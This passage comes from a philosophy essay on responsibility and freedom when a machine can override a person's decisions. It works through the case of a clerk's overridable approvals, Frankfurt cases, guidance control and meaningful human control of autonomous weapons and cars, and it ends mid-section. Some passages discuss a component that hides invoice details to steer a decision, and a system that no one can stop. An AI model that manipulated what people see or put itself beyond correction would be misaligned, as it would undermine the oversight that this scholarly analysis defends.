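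The cruder model gives equal credit for the approval to Ana's verdict and to the component being switched on, which is clearly wrong. Halpern thinks that including variables for how a result came about suggests that we care how it came about. The roofers may only care whether they get their money, but Ana's manager needs the more detailed model to decide whether to blame her. Fischer and Ravizza make a similar choice when they ask which mechanism operated. Halpern also says he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition of causation is the right one. His analysis therefore makes Frankfurt's judgement about Jones more precise but doesn't independently prove it.

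### A power to prevent

Even if the component's aim was a cause of the approval, it does not follow that the component shared in making the decision. A colleague at the next desk could have reached over and cancelled the payment. If he had wanted to stop it, it would not have gone through, so the fact that he didn't want to is also a but-for cause. The same is true of the manager, the bank and anyone else who could have blocked the payment, yet none of them approved the invoice.

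Like these bystanders, the component has the power to interfere. Simpson (2017), in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom*, describes a "Can Do" test that Niko Kolodny proposed for deciding whether one person is in another's power. We imagine that B wills to interfere with A, hold everything else fixed as far as possible, including what everyone else wills, and ask whether B interferes. If so, B has the power to interfere. Reversing G is much the same test, with a machine in B's place. It shows that the component could have prevented the approval, but not that the component did anything to bring it about.

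The model supports this because the aim can affect what Ana does only by making the component redirect her. If we hold fixed that it did not redirect her, reversing the aim doesn't change what she does, but changing her verdict does. Her verdict also explains much more about the approval, such as why she didn't query the price, while the aim explains only why nothing stopped her.

The component still differs from the colleague. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) concludes that there must be more to causation than the equations, and adds a theory of what normally happens. In the version Halpern applies in 2015, an alternative situation counts only if it is at least as normal as the actual one. People in accounts departments don't normally sabotage one another's payments, so the colleague's good behaviour doesn't count as a cause. But if the designers chose "approve"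 from a menu that also offered "refuse", choosing "refuse" would have been normal too, so the component's aim still counts as a cause. That seems right, since someone did choose the setting, though they were choosing which decisions the component would block, and Ana made the decision to pay the roofers.

Some theories of action seem to give the component a stronger claim to control. *Joint Guidance* (Mattei, 2025) surveys several accounts of controlling one's behaviour, including John Bishop's. Bishop requires the link between an intention and the matching behaviour to be sensitive, meaning that if the intention had been different, the behaviour would have been correspondingly different. Ana fails this test for the link between V and A, because she would have approved the invoice whatever her verdict. The component passes, because what Ana does would have changed with its aim. To avoid this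 result, we have to hold the component's inactivity fixed, as Halpern's definition allows, in which case Ana passes and the component fails.

Frankfurt's own account of guidance raises a harder problem. In 1978 he argued that someone can guide a movement without doing anything to it, provided they are able to intervene effectively if necessary. In his example, a driver coasting downhill is happy with the car's speed and direction, so he never touches the controls, but he is still guiding the car. Ana's component was also ready to intervene, so why wasn't the approval under the component's guidance?

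One difference is that the coasting driver relies on gravity, whereas Ana made the decision herself. Another is that the driver is ready to correct more than the component is. The driver would respond to a drift to the left, a patch of ice or a child in the road. The component would respond only if Ana were about to refuse to approve the invoice. It would not have corrected how or why she approved it, even if she had acted out of laziness or kindness, or had misread the total.

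The case for saying that a component is in control would be stronger if it had a target for every step of Ana's reasoning and would correct the smallest departure, even if it never had to. Frankfurt's supporters can consistently say that Ana would still be guiding her decision, since the reasoning would still be her own, but this is less obvious than it is for a component with one crude target.

### A thousand decisions

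Suppose now that Ana makes 1,000 decisions instead of one, and that the override is no longer perfect but changes 90 percent of the decisions it is meant to change. On her own, she would approve 970 invoices and refuse 30. A component that favours approval would turn 27 of her refusals into approvals and miss three. An equally reliable component that favours refusal would turn 873 of her approvals into refusals.

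| | No component | Component favours approval | Component favours refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total approvals | 970 | 997 | 97 |
| Approvals that Ana guided | 970 | 970 | 97 |
| Total refusals | 30 | 3 | 903 |
| Refusals that Ana guided | 30 | 3 | 30 |
| Decisions that the component redirected | 0 | 27 | 873 |

With the component that favours approval, Ana guided 970 of the 997 approvals, or about 97 percent. She guided those 970 just as she would have without the component, and she did not guide the other 27, so the percentage is her share of the approvals, not her degree of control over each one. An auditor who picked an approved invoice at random would probably find one she guided, but would need a record of the component's activity to be sure. The three refusals are certainly hers, because the component could only have produced approvals.

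The total is another matter. If Ana alone would approve *n* of the 1,000 invoices, the component that favours approval adds 90 percent of the rest:

approvals = *n* + 0.9 × (1,000 − *n*) = 900 + 0.1*n*

With the aim reversed, only a tenth of Ana's approvals stand, so the total is 0.1*n*. Reversing the aim changes the total by 900, whatever Ana thinks of the invoices. Ana can change it by at most 100, by approving every invoice instead of refusing every one.

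So almost every approval can be Ana's own even though the overall pattern depends mainly on the machine. The machine added only 27 approvals, and without it there would still have been 970. But it ensured that the total would be high. If a much stricter clerk had taken Ana's place and wanted to approve only 500 invoices, the total would still have been 950.

### Active and virtual control

The philosopher Philip Pettit draws a similar distinction about social behaviour. Economists often explain what people do by self-interest, but people seldom seem to think about their own advantage when they keep a promise or help a neighbour. In *Rational choice, functional selection and empty black boxes*, Pettit (2000) suggests that self-interest can still explain why such behaviour is resilient, even if it does not explain why the behaviour arose or continues.

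Hindriks (2021), in *Rules, Equilibria and Virtual Control*, describes Pettit's analogy of a ball that rolls in a straight line between two rows of posts. The posts don't propel the ball, but they would keep it on course if it strayed. Pettit calls them standby or virtual causes. In the same way, he thinks, custom and moral commitment usually have active control of what people do, while self-interest has only virtual control. He compares self-interest to a co-pilot who takes over when people's usual behaviour harms their interests too much. He also compares it to a heating system that comes on only when the room is far from the target temperature.

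Pettit also writes about a horse that, as Shand (2014) puts it in a review of Pettit's book *Just Freedom*, may go where it likes, although its rider may take up the reins again at any moment. Pettit uses this image to make a point about freedom, but it also illustrates the two kinds of control. While the reins are slack, the horse has active control because it picks its own way along the path. The rider has virtual control because the horse will not get far in a direction the rider dislikes.

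Ana has active control of her approvals, and the component has virtual control of them. This is a better answer than calling one of them simply "in control", because it explains both why she approved the roofers' invoice and why the approval rate would have stayed high under a stricter clerk. Whether Ana is free is a separate question. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, holds that people are less free when another agent has the power to interfere with them, even if that power goes unused and they never learn of it.

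Hindriks doubts that Pettit's examples show virtual control. In one, a golf club raises its fees and a member wonders whether to leave, then remembers that the club has been useful for meeting professional contacts. Pettit says that self-interest takes over at this point. Hindriks replies that people often compare fees and packages before they join a golf club, so self-interest was probably at work from the start. He makes the same objection to Pettit's claim that slave owners kept slaves mainly out of habit or moral conviction and fell back on self-interest only when critics challenged them. He points out that slaves were cheap labour and that people bought them on a market.

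Hindriks also objects that Pettit's theory lets only one factor explain a given behaviour, although people often follow a rule partly because it is the rule and partly because it suits them. Both objections are reasonable, and they raise a practical problem for Ana's case, because a factor that never has to intervene can look, from outside, just like one that has influenced behaviour throughout.

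### When the component isn't really on standby

The model suggests a way to tell the difference. If the component is only on standby, Ana would reach the same verdict about the same invoice even if someone switched the component off or reversed its aim. The story about the roofers stipulated that she would have had the same thoughts without the component, but this could be false in several ways.

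Suppose Ana finds out about the component. She sees little point in checking invoices, since almost any refusal will turn into an approval, so she stops checking and approves them all. Without the component, she would have refused 30 of them, so its being switched on is a but-for cause of each of those 30 payments. Yet a log of its interventions would be empty, because the component has changed her behaviour so thoroughly that it has nothing to redirect. The company might take the empty log as proof that Ana was making all the decisions herself.

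Even Frankfurt's argument doesn't support the claim that Ana is responsible for these 30 approvals, because the override is now part of why she acted. It is nearly true that she approved them only because she could not have done otherwise, which Frankfurt accepts as an excuse. She still guides her approvals in one sense, because giving up on a pointless check is a response to a reason, but that reason came from the component.

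Ana could also adapt without knowing about the component. Hindriks cites Cristina Bicchieri's view that people typically obey a new social norm because of sanctions and later come to see it as legitimate, so the sanctions hardly matter any more. Similarly, suppose the component redirects 27 of Ana's early refusals, and each time she feels as if she has changed her mind. She might gradually conclude that doubtful invoices usually turn out to be fine. Years later the component might never need to act, but only because of its early redirections.

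A component with a helpful aim can change the person too. If Ana knows that the component will block any overpayment, she may check less carefully, and it may then block an inflated bill that she would once have caught. Halpern discusses a similar case, in which an assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has already added the antidote, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. If we hold the poisoning fixed, the antidote saved the victim, so it is a cause of the victim's survival under every version of the definition, even though there would have been no poison without it. A company that counted the overpayments its component had blocked could make the same mistake, by crediting the component with stopping errors that Ana made only because she relied on it.

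Someone might even exploit an override. Ann Whittle describes Wiley Frank, who wants to kill Furt and discovers that a neuroscientist's device will make him do it if he doesn't decide to do it himself. He waits for the device to act so that he will have a perfect excuse. Whittle thinks he is responsible for the killing whether he decides on it himself or waits. Sartorio finds this very puzzling, because she thinks that doing something and failing to do it can never make a person responsible for the same thing. She compares Wiley Frank with an assassin who sees that a second assassin will shoot if he doesn't, and holds his fire to avoid the blame. In her view, only the second assassin is to blame for the death, although the first is still blameworthy for his murderous intent.

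Sartorio is right that Wiley Frank does not guide the killing, since the device produces it. But Frank does guide the waiting, and he waits because he knows what the device will do. This distinguishes him from people whose overrides stay idle and from someone whom a device takes by surprise. If Ana wanted a friend's inflated bill to go through, she could put off deciding until the component intervened.

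### Control over what Ana sees

A component can also influence Ana's verdict without redirecting her reasoning. Suppose it controls what appears on her screen and hides the line showing that the roofers charged twice for the same tiles. She deliberates carefully about everything she can see and approves the bill. If the component had had the opposite aim, it would have shown her the line and she would have refused. Its aim is therefore a cause of the approval even if we hold fixed that it did not redirect her, because the aim works through her own verdict.

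In Pettit's account, interfering with a choice includes misrepresenting an option, whether by deceiving people or by manipulating how they perceive or understand it. By that standard, the component uses its power to interfere whenever it hides an invoice's details.

Ana's deliberation passes Fischer and Ravizza's test for guiding the approval, because it would have responded to the duplicate charge if she had known about it, but she did not know. In an example of Sartorio's, someone presses a button to hear it squeak, and the press also destroys a village. They are responsible for the destruction if they know the button will cause it but not if they have no idea, although the chain of causes is the same in both cases. Sartorio usually treats knowledge and control as separate conditions of responsibility, but she accepts that there is some reason to think that acting freely requires knowledge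 as well.

The two conditions are hard to separate in Ana's case because the component controls the outcome by controlling what she knows. It is natural to say that she guided her decision but the component guided her to it, much as a swindler guides a victim into willingly signing a contract.

### When the machine becomes part of deciding

Now suppose the component helps Ana by adding up the figures, comparing prices and giving her a sense of whether a bill looks right. After a few years, she can no longer assess an invoice without it. V was supposed to be the conclusion her own deliberation would reach if nothing disturbed it. But if the component switched off, she would reach no conclusion, or only a poor guess. If she reached no conclusion, we would have no verdict of hers to compare with the machine's aim.

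At this point it makes little sense to ask which part is in control. We can still ask whether the combined process responds to reasons and whether Ana has made it her own, though the answers depend on what we count as a single mechanism. People already use outside help to control themselves, for example by leaving their credit cards at home when they go shopping. In *Recomposing the Will*, Hall, Johansson and de Leon (2013) propose that sensors and computers could extend this sort of self-binding and help people monitor themselves. A device used that way seems to add to a person's control.

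Ovenden (2018), in *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip*, argues that ownership and responsiveness are not enough for guidance control. Akrasia, or weakness of will, is acting intentionally against one's own judgement about what one ought to do. Ovenden describes an agent who acts intentionally and meets all of Fischer and Ravizza's conditions but who, intuitively, does not guide the action.

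Suppose Ana has a weakness for a charming supplier and tends to approve his bills even when she thinks she should refuse them. She has a chip of this general kind fitted, and whenever she is about to give in, it makes her do what she judges best. She understands how it works and regards what it does as her own doing. When one of his bills arrives, she judges that she should refuse it but starts to give in, and the chip makes her refuse.

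The chip's aim is whatever Ana judges best, so if she changes her mind about a bill, the outcome changes too. Her position is almost the reverse of what it was with the standby component. She controls the overall pattern of refusals, but it is doubtful whether she guides the ones the chip produces.

Freedman (2017) describes akrasia as a failure of control but not an absence of it, which helps explain the doubt. Ana has control when she gives in to the supplier, but she uses it badly. When the chip acts, it does for her what she failed to do. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Pettit's *A Theory of Freedom* distinguishes being able to identify with what one does from having to look on as a bystander. Ana seems to do both, because she fully approves of the refusal and also watches it happen.

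Fischer could reply that the chip is now part of Ana's mechanism, and that she guides her refusals with it as a driver guides a car with power steering. But power steering amplifies a movement the driver is making, whereas the chip acts when Ana is heading the other way. Ovenden also assumes that having guidance control means actually guiding one's action. Fischer could avoid the objection by treating "guidance control" purely as a technical term. But he introduced the term with the example of a driver steering round a corner, and it would lose much of its appeal if it had nothing to do with guiding.

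On balance, the objection seems sound for the refusals the chip produces. It does not apply when Ana refuses the supplier unaided, because the chip is then idle and she guides her refusal in the ordinary way.

Ana and her original component do not jointly guide an approval merely because V and G agree, so their agreement does not spare us from choosing which of them is in control. Mattei shows that joint guidance takes more than a shared goal. Two climbers, Alice and Bob, plan to lean back over a cliff on the count of three and descend together. At "three" they both faint from fear, slump into exactly the right position and descend in perfect synchrony. Everything happens as they intended, and their intention led to it, but neither of them was in control.

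Mattei holds that joint guidance requires people to represent one another's tasks as well as their own, and to have a sense of commitment to the joint activity. The account is about people, but a machine might meet part of it. A component that predicts Ana's verdicts already represents her task in some way, and once she knows about it she can represent what it does. Mattei thinks that mere exposure to coordination can give people a sense of commitment automatically, so Ana might come to feel committed to a joint activity with the component. But nothing in the component's design gives it a similar commitment to her. It checks her verdict against a setting, and if her employer changed the setting overnight, it would start blocking the kinds of decisions it had allowed the day before.

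## Who answers for outcomes and omissions when a machine shares control?

When Ana approved the roofers' invoice, all she did was press a key. Her manager is angry that the company overpaid as a result and that Ana didn't refuse the bill. Fischer and Ravizza first developed their account of guidance control for actions like the key press. They then had to extend it to outcomes, such as the overpayment, and omissions, such as Ana's failure to refuse the bill.

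### From the movement to the outcome

On their account, the path to an outcome has two links. One runs from the person's deliberation to a bodily movement, and the other runs from the movement to an event in the world. Fischer and Ravizza (1992), in *The Inevitable*, require both links to respond in the right way. In Fischer's later statement of the test, a person makes a movement through mechanism M, and the movement causes outcome C through process P. The person has guidance control of C only if there is some different movement, D, that meets two conditions:

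1. In some possible scenario where M operates, the person has a reason to make movement D and makes it for that reason.
2. If the person made movement D, the same type of process ran, and no *triggering event* occurred that did not occur in fact, C would not happen.

A triggering event is one that would start a chain of causes leading to C, such as another person's act or a bolt of lightning. The second condition therefore sets unused backup causes aside, just as the test of Zappa's banjo playing set aside the demon. (The mechanism must also be the person's own and moderately responsive to reasons. The 1992 version asked only for weak responsiveness.)

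In one of their missile cases, Elizabeth has already launched a missile at Washington. Joan had nothing to do with the launch. She is too close to Washington to keep the missile from hitting it, but she has a weapon that can deflect the missile to a less populous part of the city, and she uses it. Joan seems responsible for which part of the city the missile hit, but not for its hitting Washington.

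The test gives both results. Joan's deliberation responds to reasons, so the first link holds. If she had left her weapon alone (D), the missile would have hit a different district, so the choice of district depended on her. But it would still have hit Washington, because Elizabeth actually launched it and the test does not let us set that launch aside.

*The Requirement of Alternative Possibilities for Moral Responsibility* (Whiteley, 1992) describes a companion case in which Elizabeth launches a missile at Washington for her own evil reasons. A device in her brain would have made her launch it if she had not done so herself, but it stays idle. Like Joan, she could not have kept a missile from hitting the city. But because the device never intervened, we set its intervention aside when we ask what would have happened if she had held back. No missile would then have hit Washington, so Elizabeth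 is responsible for the fact that one did.

Simpler principles have trouble with one case or the other. Robert Heinaman held that people are responsible for a state of affairs if they knowingly and intentionally do something that helps to explain it. Fischer and Ravizza object that this would make Joan responsible for the bombing of Washington. Van Inwagen held that people are responsible for a state of affairs only if they could have prevented it, which would excuse Elizabeth. He can add that she is responsible for the particular bombing that occurred, because a bombing caused by the device would have been a different event. Even so, it is hard to believe that she is not responsible for the fact that a missile hit the city, since she launched it.

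By this test, Ana has guidance control of the payment to the roofers. She could have had a reason to press "refuse", and if she had pressed it and the component had not intervened, the roofers would not have been paid. She would be more like Joan if the company had already committed to paying and she only chose which account the money came from.

The first link breaks in the 27 cases where the component turned Ana's refusals into approvals, because her own deliberation no longer led to the key press. But someone chose the component's setting through ordinary deliberation, and if they had chosen differently, Ana would have refused those 27 bills. If that person knew what the setting would do, they answer for the 27 payments much as Elizabeth answers for her missile.

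A machine might also act at the same moment as a person. Fischer and Ravizza discuss two assassins, Charlie and Betty, who shoot a president at the same instant without knowing about each other. Either bullet would have been enough. Because Betty's shot really happened, the test as it stands would clear Charlie, and by the same reasoning Betty. Fischer and Ravizza therefore "bracket" the other shot when they test each assassin, and they hold both at least partly responsible. If the company's software had released the roofers' payment in the same second as Ana approved it, bracketing would keep her responsible too. Fischer and Ravizza admit that joint responsibility is complex and that their account of it is incomplete. In *Moral Responsibility and Jointly Determined Consequences*, Brown rejects their more basic claim that responsibility for consequences depends on whether the consequences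 respond to what the person does.

### The swimmer and the sharks

In 1991 Fischer and Ravizza thought that responsibility for omissions worked differently from responsibility for acts. In their example of an act, Matthew sees a child struggling in the sea, thinks quickly, swims out and rescues the child. If he had considered not helping, irresistible guilt would have made him jump in anyway. He deserves praise for the rescue, although he could not have avoided attempting it.

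John also sees a struggling child. He believes he could save the child with very little effort, but he doesn't feel like making any, and he walks on. He doesn't know that the water is full of sharks that would have eaten him before he reached the child. John may be responsible for deciding not to try and for not trying, but he does not seem responsible for not saving the child.

The same pattern appears when the omitted act is bad. A small-time thug decides against robbing an old man whose Mercedes has a flat tyre. The thug doesn't know that the Mafia has hidden drugs in the boot and that five gunmen would have shot anyone who threatened the driver. Fischer thinks the thug may be responsible for deciding against the robbery, but not for the fact that he did not rob the man.

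Fischer and Ravizza concluded that someone can be responsible for an act without having been able to refrain from it, but can be responsible for an omission only if they could have performed the omitted act. Whiteley defended this asymmetry, partly because it tied responsibility for omissions to control.

Frankfurt replied in 1994 by changing the reason why John could not have saved the child. Suppose there are no sharks, but if John had begun to consider a rescue, an irresistible desire to do something else would have driven the thought from his mind. He still could not have saved the child, but now he does seem responsible for not doing so. In Randolph Clarke's case, Sam forgets his promise to babysit. A scientist is monitoring Sam's thoughts and would have stopped him from remembering, but never has to. Sam seems responsible for not turning up.

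Alison McIntyre described a forest ranger who lazily decides not to start a backfire that would halt an advancing fire. In one version, the ranger's fuel has leaked out and the matches are wet. In the other, a neurologist would have blocked any decision to act. The ranger seems responsible for failing to stop the fire only in the second version. Clarke and McIntyre attributed the difference to whether the person would have succeeded if they had decided to act and tried.

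These cases show that something other than inability excuses John when there are sharks, since he is equally unable when the obstacle is in his own mind. Fischer therefore gave up the asymmetry in his 1997 paper and applied the two-link test to omissions. To identify the mechanism that leads to an omission, he adopted Carl Ginet's suggestion that it is whatever leads to what the person does instead. John walked on along the beach, so we test the deliberation that led him to walk on.

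That deliberation responds to reasons in both versions of the story, but the second link differs. With sharks in the water, the child would have drowned even if John had swum out. In Frankfurt's version, the child would have lived if John had swum out, because we set aside the irresistible desire, which never arose. John therefore has guidance control of his failure to save the child in Frankfurt's version but not when there are sharks, and he needs no alternatives in either case. This also removes the advantage Whiteley saw in the asymmetry, because omissions stay connected with control.

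McIntyre objected with the case of a guest at an entomologists' party who politely declines fried crickets. The guest could have decided to eat some only after a closer look, but that look would have caused overwhelming revulsion. Fischer's theory implies that the guest is responsible for not eating the crickets, which McIntyre finds implausible. Fischer accepts this implication because the revulsion played no part in the refusal. He is right to treat the guest like Frankfurt's John. The implication sounds odd mainly because "responsible" suggests wrongdoing, and declining crickets isn't wrong.

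### Sartorio's challenge

It is harder to explain why the test doesn't set the sharks aside as well, since they never attacked. Presumably the reason is that an attack would have stopped the rescue but would not have started the drowning. The difference between the two versions of John depends on this fine distinction.

Sartorio discusses a puzzle that Peter Graham raised. Pete sees someone attack an innocent person and decides not to call the police. In one version, the phone lines are already dead. In another, they work, but the attacker's accomplice would have cut them if Pete had tried to call. In a third, a neuroscientist would have forced Pete to decide against calling if he had not decided that on his own. Pete does not seem responsible for failing to call when the lines are already dead. It is hard to see why it should matter whether the lines are already dead or would have gone dead,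 or why an accomplice who would have cut the lines should excuse Pete when a neuroscientist who would have forced his decision does not.

Sartorio treats all three versions alike and says that Pete is never responsible for failing to call the police. She distinguishes his decision not to pick up the phone, which is a mental act, from his failure to decide to pick it up, which is a mental omission. Pete is responsible for the decision. But she argues that the omission is the reason the police did not get a call, and that Pete isn't responsible for the omission because the neuroscientist would not have let him decide to pick up the phone. She therefore brings back an asymmetry between acts and omissions, though she still accepts Frankfurt's verdict about acts.

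Fischer can answer part of this. Dead phone lines are part of the world Pete acts in, whereas the neuroscientist would have replaced the process that actually led to his inaction. The accomplice case is harder for Fischer, because the accomplice never cuts the lines, and cutting them would not have affected Pete's deliberation. Sartorio's view is tidier, but Fischer denies the claim it depends on, that people are not responsible for failing to make a decision they could not have made.

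Fischer and Sartorio can agree that Ana is responsible for paying the roofers under the present system, because nobody gets paid until she approves the bill. They would disagree if the company changed the software to pay every bill unless she refused it. Suppose Ana then has the same thoughts about the roofers' invoice, decides to let it through and presses nothing, while the component stands by as before. On Fischer's view nothing important has changed, whereas on Sartorio's Ana is still responsible for her decision but no longer for the company's failure to keep its money. It is hard to believe that a new default setting could make that much difference, which is a reason to prefer Fischer's view.

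### When the component does nothing

The component did not stop the padded bill either. Fischer uses "omission" so widely that anyone who does not do a thing omits to do it, which means that we are all omitting to stop the Earth's rotation. In that sense the component omitted to stop the payment, but so did every other object in the office.

The component can be responsible for this omission only if it has guidance control of it, and guidance control requires ownership. The component has no view of itself, so only a person could answer for its inactivity.

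The two-link test yields too many candidates, from the designers who chose the component's aim to the colleague who could have cancelled the payment. Most of them did not know the bill was padded, and most had no duty to check. Whiteley points out that Fischer and Ravizza's theory is about who is a candidate for praise or blame. It does not settle whom we should actually blame.

Duties limit who is responsible for an omission. If the designers sold the component as a safeguard against overpayment, and it let the roofers' bill through because they had never tested it on duplicate charges, its inactivity results from their omission. If they sold it only as a way of preventing refusals, they had not taken on a duty to catch padded bills, though they may still have to defend the decision to build such a component.

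But suppose the designers did test the component, the manager trained Ana properly, and it still missed the bill for a reason nobody could have foreseen. Then no one seems to answer for the failure, which philosophers call a responsibility gap. Andreas Matthias wrote about such gaps in 2004, and Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that they make autonomous weapons impermissible, because the law of war requires that someone can justly be held responsible for each death.

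Some philosophers deny that machines create such gaps, while others have proposed ways to deal with them. Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, for example, hold the drivers of self-driving cars collectively responsible, which could justify a compulsory tax or insurance. Another approach is to design machines so that the gaps never arise.

### Meaningful human control

Campaigners and diplomats in the debate over autonomous weapons adopted the slogan "meaningful human control" for what such a design should preserve, but they had no detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, built one from guidance control. Fischer and Ravizza were mainly concerned with processes inside one person's mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process through which people act, and they adapt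 both halves of the theory:

- **Tracking** corresponds to responsiveness. The system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, however many devices stand between people and the final effect.
- **Tracing** corresponds to ownership. At least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do, or be in a position to, and must also be able to understand that others may fairly blame them for its effects.

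The idea of tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief counts as knowledge only if it would have been different had the facts been different. A system can get the right answers without tracking the right thing. One image classifier seemed to tell wolves from huskies, but it was detecting snow, because most of its wolf photographs had snow in the background, and it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

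Tracing extends the idea that a drunk driver's responsibility goes back to the decision to drink. When a machine shares control, responsibility may go back to someone other than the operator. A pilot should check that a collision-avoidance system will allow a safe response before relying on it, but has to trust engineers and inspectors for much of that knowledge. If the pilot did everything that could reasonably be expected, the engineers and inspectors may be responsible for a crash.

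One person must satisfy both conditions of tracing. Suppose the component's programmers know it can't recognise a padded bill but assume the manager is answerable for payments. The manager accepts this but believes the component catches padded bills. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar division between the programmers of a weapon and its commanders, and say it leaves a responsibility gap. But their definition counts people who are *in a position* to understand the system. A manager who could easily have asked the programmers would therefore satisfy it, and there would be a gap only if the manager had no fair chance of finding out.

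Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that people can exercise meaningful human control from a distance and in advance. They therefore reject the view, held by some critics of autonomous weapons, that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. They also think that someone who merely presses a button when a light comes on may not have meaningful control. But they doubt that commanders currently understand autonomous weapons well enough to satisfy the tracing condition.

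### A car with two drivers

A dual-mode car reverses the roles of Ana and her component, so the machine steers and a person stands by to override it. In 2016 a driver died when a Tesla in its "autopilot" mode failed to detect a lorry crossing the road. The company argued in its defence that the driver had not been supervising the car properly, despite several warnings.

*Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) uses the crash to explain both conditions. It was doubtful whether the tracing condition was met, because the manufacturer knew the system's limits but placed responsibility on drivers. Drivers might accept that responsibility while overestimating what the car could do or their own ability to take over in time.

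For tracking, they arrange reasons on a scale by how closely each influences the system's behaviour. An intention to brake is *proximal*. A plan to get home safely is more *distal*, and a society's traffic laws are more distal still. The Tesla responded well to proximal reasons, since it would have slowed down if the driver had braked. It did not respond to the driver's more general aim of arriving alive. It did not detect the lorry or the fact that the driver was not going to intervene, so it did not slow down and pull over.

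A driver in that position has regulative control of the car but is not guiding it. His failure to brake is an omission. The second link holds because braking in time would have prevented the crash. Any excuse must therefore depend on whether he knew, or could fairly have been expected to know, that he needed to brake. Poor training and a misleading name like "autopilot" are relevant to that.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that more automation can increase human control if it makes the car respond better to what people want. They suggest that a car should respond to the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. In their first story, a woman is driving home through fog. The car lets her steer until she is about to hit a wreck, then swerves around it because she wants to get home safely.

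In Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's second story, a tired man reaches the same wreck and wants to drive on. His car disconnects the wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to go and help. It overrides both his intention to accelerate and his plan to go home because it gives priority to the legal duty to rescue. They say they are not necessarily recommending such a car, but by their criteria it could be under meaningful human control even though the driver has lost control of it.

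### Whose reasons?

A car that obeys lawmakers and ignores its driver raises the question of whose reasons a system should track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human and leave the rest to be settled case by case. They allow that a weapon can be under meaningful human control even when a commander knowingly uses it for an unlawful attack, because the weapon is responding to the commander's bad reasons.

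Veluwenkamp (2022) argues that supporters of the theory have confused two kinds of reason. A *motivating* reason is the mental state that leads someone to act, and a *normative* reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. Alida takes an umbrella to work because she thinks it will rain. If it will stay dry, she has a motivating reason but no normative one. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio talk about intentions and plans, which are much closer to motivating reasons.

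Veluwenkamp thinks tracking should concern normative reasons, because Fischer and Ravizza's theory does. Addicts act on motivating reasons, since they want the drug and believe taking it will satisfy them, but they lack control because they can't respond to the good reasons for stopping.

If Ana's employer wants every supplier paid quickly, a component that forces approvals tracks the employer's motivating reasons very well. But it does not track the fact that a roof is unfinished, which is a normative reason to refuse the bill.

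But normative reasons may not belong to anyone in particular. On a traditional utilitarian view, a reason for one person to prevent some harm is equally a reason for everyone else. The fact that a bill is padded would then be a reason for Ana, her manager and the designers alike to stop the payment. If the component responded to that fact, its response would not show which of them was in control. Veluwenkamp gives supporters of meaningful human control three options. They could reject such moral theories, require systems to track motivating reasons and give up the support of Fischer and Ravizza's theory, or, as Veluwenkamp prefers, let tracing alone determine who is responsible.

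That seems the best of the three, but it has a drawback. On Veluwenkamp's reading, the weapon in the unlawful attack does not track the relevant reasons, so it is not under meaningful human control. Yet the commander is plainly responsible for the attack, even though "meaningful human control" was supposed to name the control that responsibility requires. It would be clearer to treat tracking as a standard for whether a system behaves acceptably, and tracing as the way to find out who answers for its behavior.

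### Turning the conditions into checks

Engineers have begun to make these conditions measurable. *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* (Calvert, 2025) reviews work on weapons, driving and surgery and proposes common principles, because interpretations of the concept have been diverging. In earlier research on automated driving, Calvert and colleagues produced a score for tracing. They identified the parts of the driving system, including the driver, the vehicle and surrounding traffic, and rated how far each person involved could exert meaningful control. Such a score can help engineers compare designs, as long as a high rating for one person's knowledge can't make up for the lack of anyone who both has that knowledge and accepts responsibility.

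Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini distinguish three policies for weapons. People can confine a weapon to a limited set of operations, keep every critical event under human control, or monitor the weapon constantly and intervene when necessary. Kwik's framework concentrates on the weapon's operator, and Calvert criticises it for leaving out the many other people who can influence what a weapon does.

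Surgical robots usually copy the movements of a surgeon's hands, and the surgeon can override them at any time. On one scale of their autonomy, from zero to five, a robot that can constrain or correct the surgeon's movements is at level one, and a robot that plans how to carry out a task under human supervision is at level three. Ana's component would presumably be near the bottom of such a scale, because it does so little. But it has the final say over her decisions, which a much more autonomous robot under a surgeon's supervision might not have. We therefore still have to ask who can override whom, whatever a machine's level of autonomy.

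### Could both conditions hold if no one could stop the system?

Neither condition, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define it, mentions a power to stop the system. The car that pulled over against its driver's wishes doesn't show whether the conditions can be met without that power, because its manufacturer could presumably have reprogrammed it. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio mention a vehicle on Mars that responds to people on Earth after a delay of about 14 minutes. Suppose its engineers understood it and accepted responsibility for it before the launch, and its radio receiver then breaks. No human can now stop the vehicle, but it still avoids craters as the engineers intended.

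Whether the vehicle still satisfies tracking depends on which reasons it has to track. If it has to track what the engineers currently want, it fails as soon as they want it to stop, because it can't respond to that wish. Controllers could always stop a system that tracked everything they wanted. If the relevant reasons are normative, as Veluwenkamp argues, the vehicle can satisfy tracking without obeying anyone, provided it would detect any fact that is a good reason to stop. That might be realistic for craters, but much less so for a machine that worked among people, where a good reason to stop might be something its designers had never thought of.

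It is less clear whether the Mars vehicle meets the tracing condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say tracing requires people who are able and motivated to take steps to prevent unwanted outcomes. The vehicle passes if it is enough that the engineers could take those steps before the launch, but fails if someone must be able to take them throughout. Heather Roff and Richard Moyes, whom Calvert cites, make the stricter requirement explicit for weapons. They require "a potential for timely intervention".

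The less demanding reading fits guidance control better. The engineers chose to launch the vehicle and knew what it would do, so they can answer for its movements even if they cannot stop it now. Most defenders of PAP could agree, since the engineers could have chosen not to launch it. An off switch is still important because the engineers may have been wrong about what the vehicle would respond to, and without a switch they would be responsible for a mistake they could no longer correct.

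## Is a person free while a machine holds an unused power to redirect?

Ana can be responsible for paying the roofers and still object to having the component in her head. Responsibility concerns what she did, whereas she objects to a situation in which someone else has chosen which decisions are closed to her. That situation is the same on days when she approves nothing. Philosophers who agree with Frankfurt about responsibility can still disagree about this kind of freedom, and much of their debate is about an imaginary computer called the God Machine.

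### The God Machine

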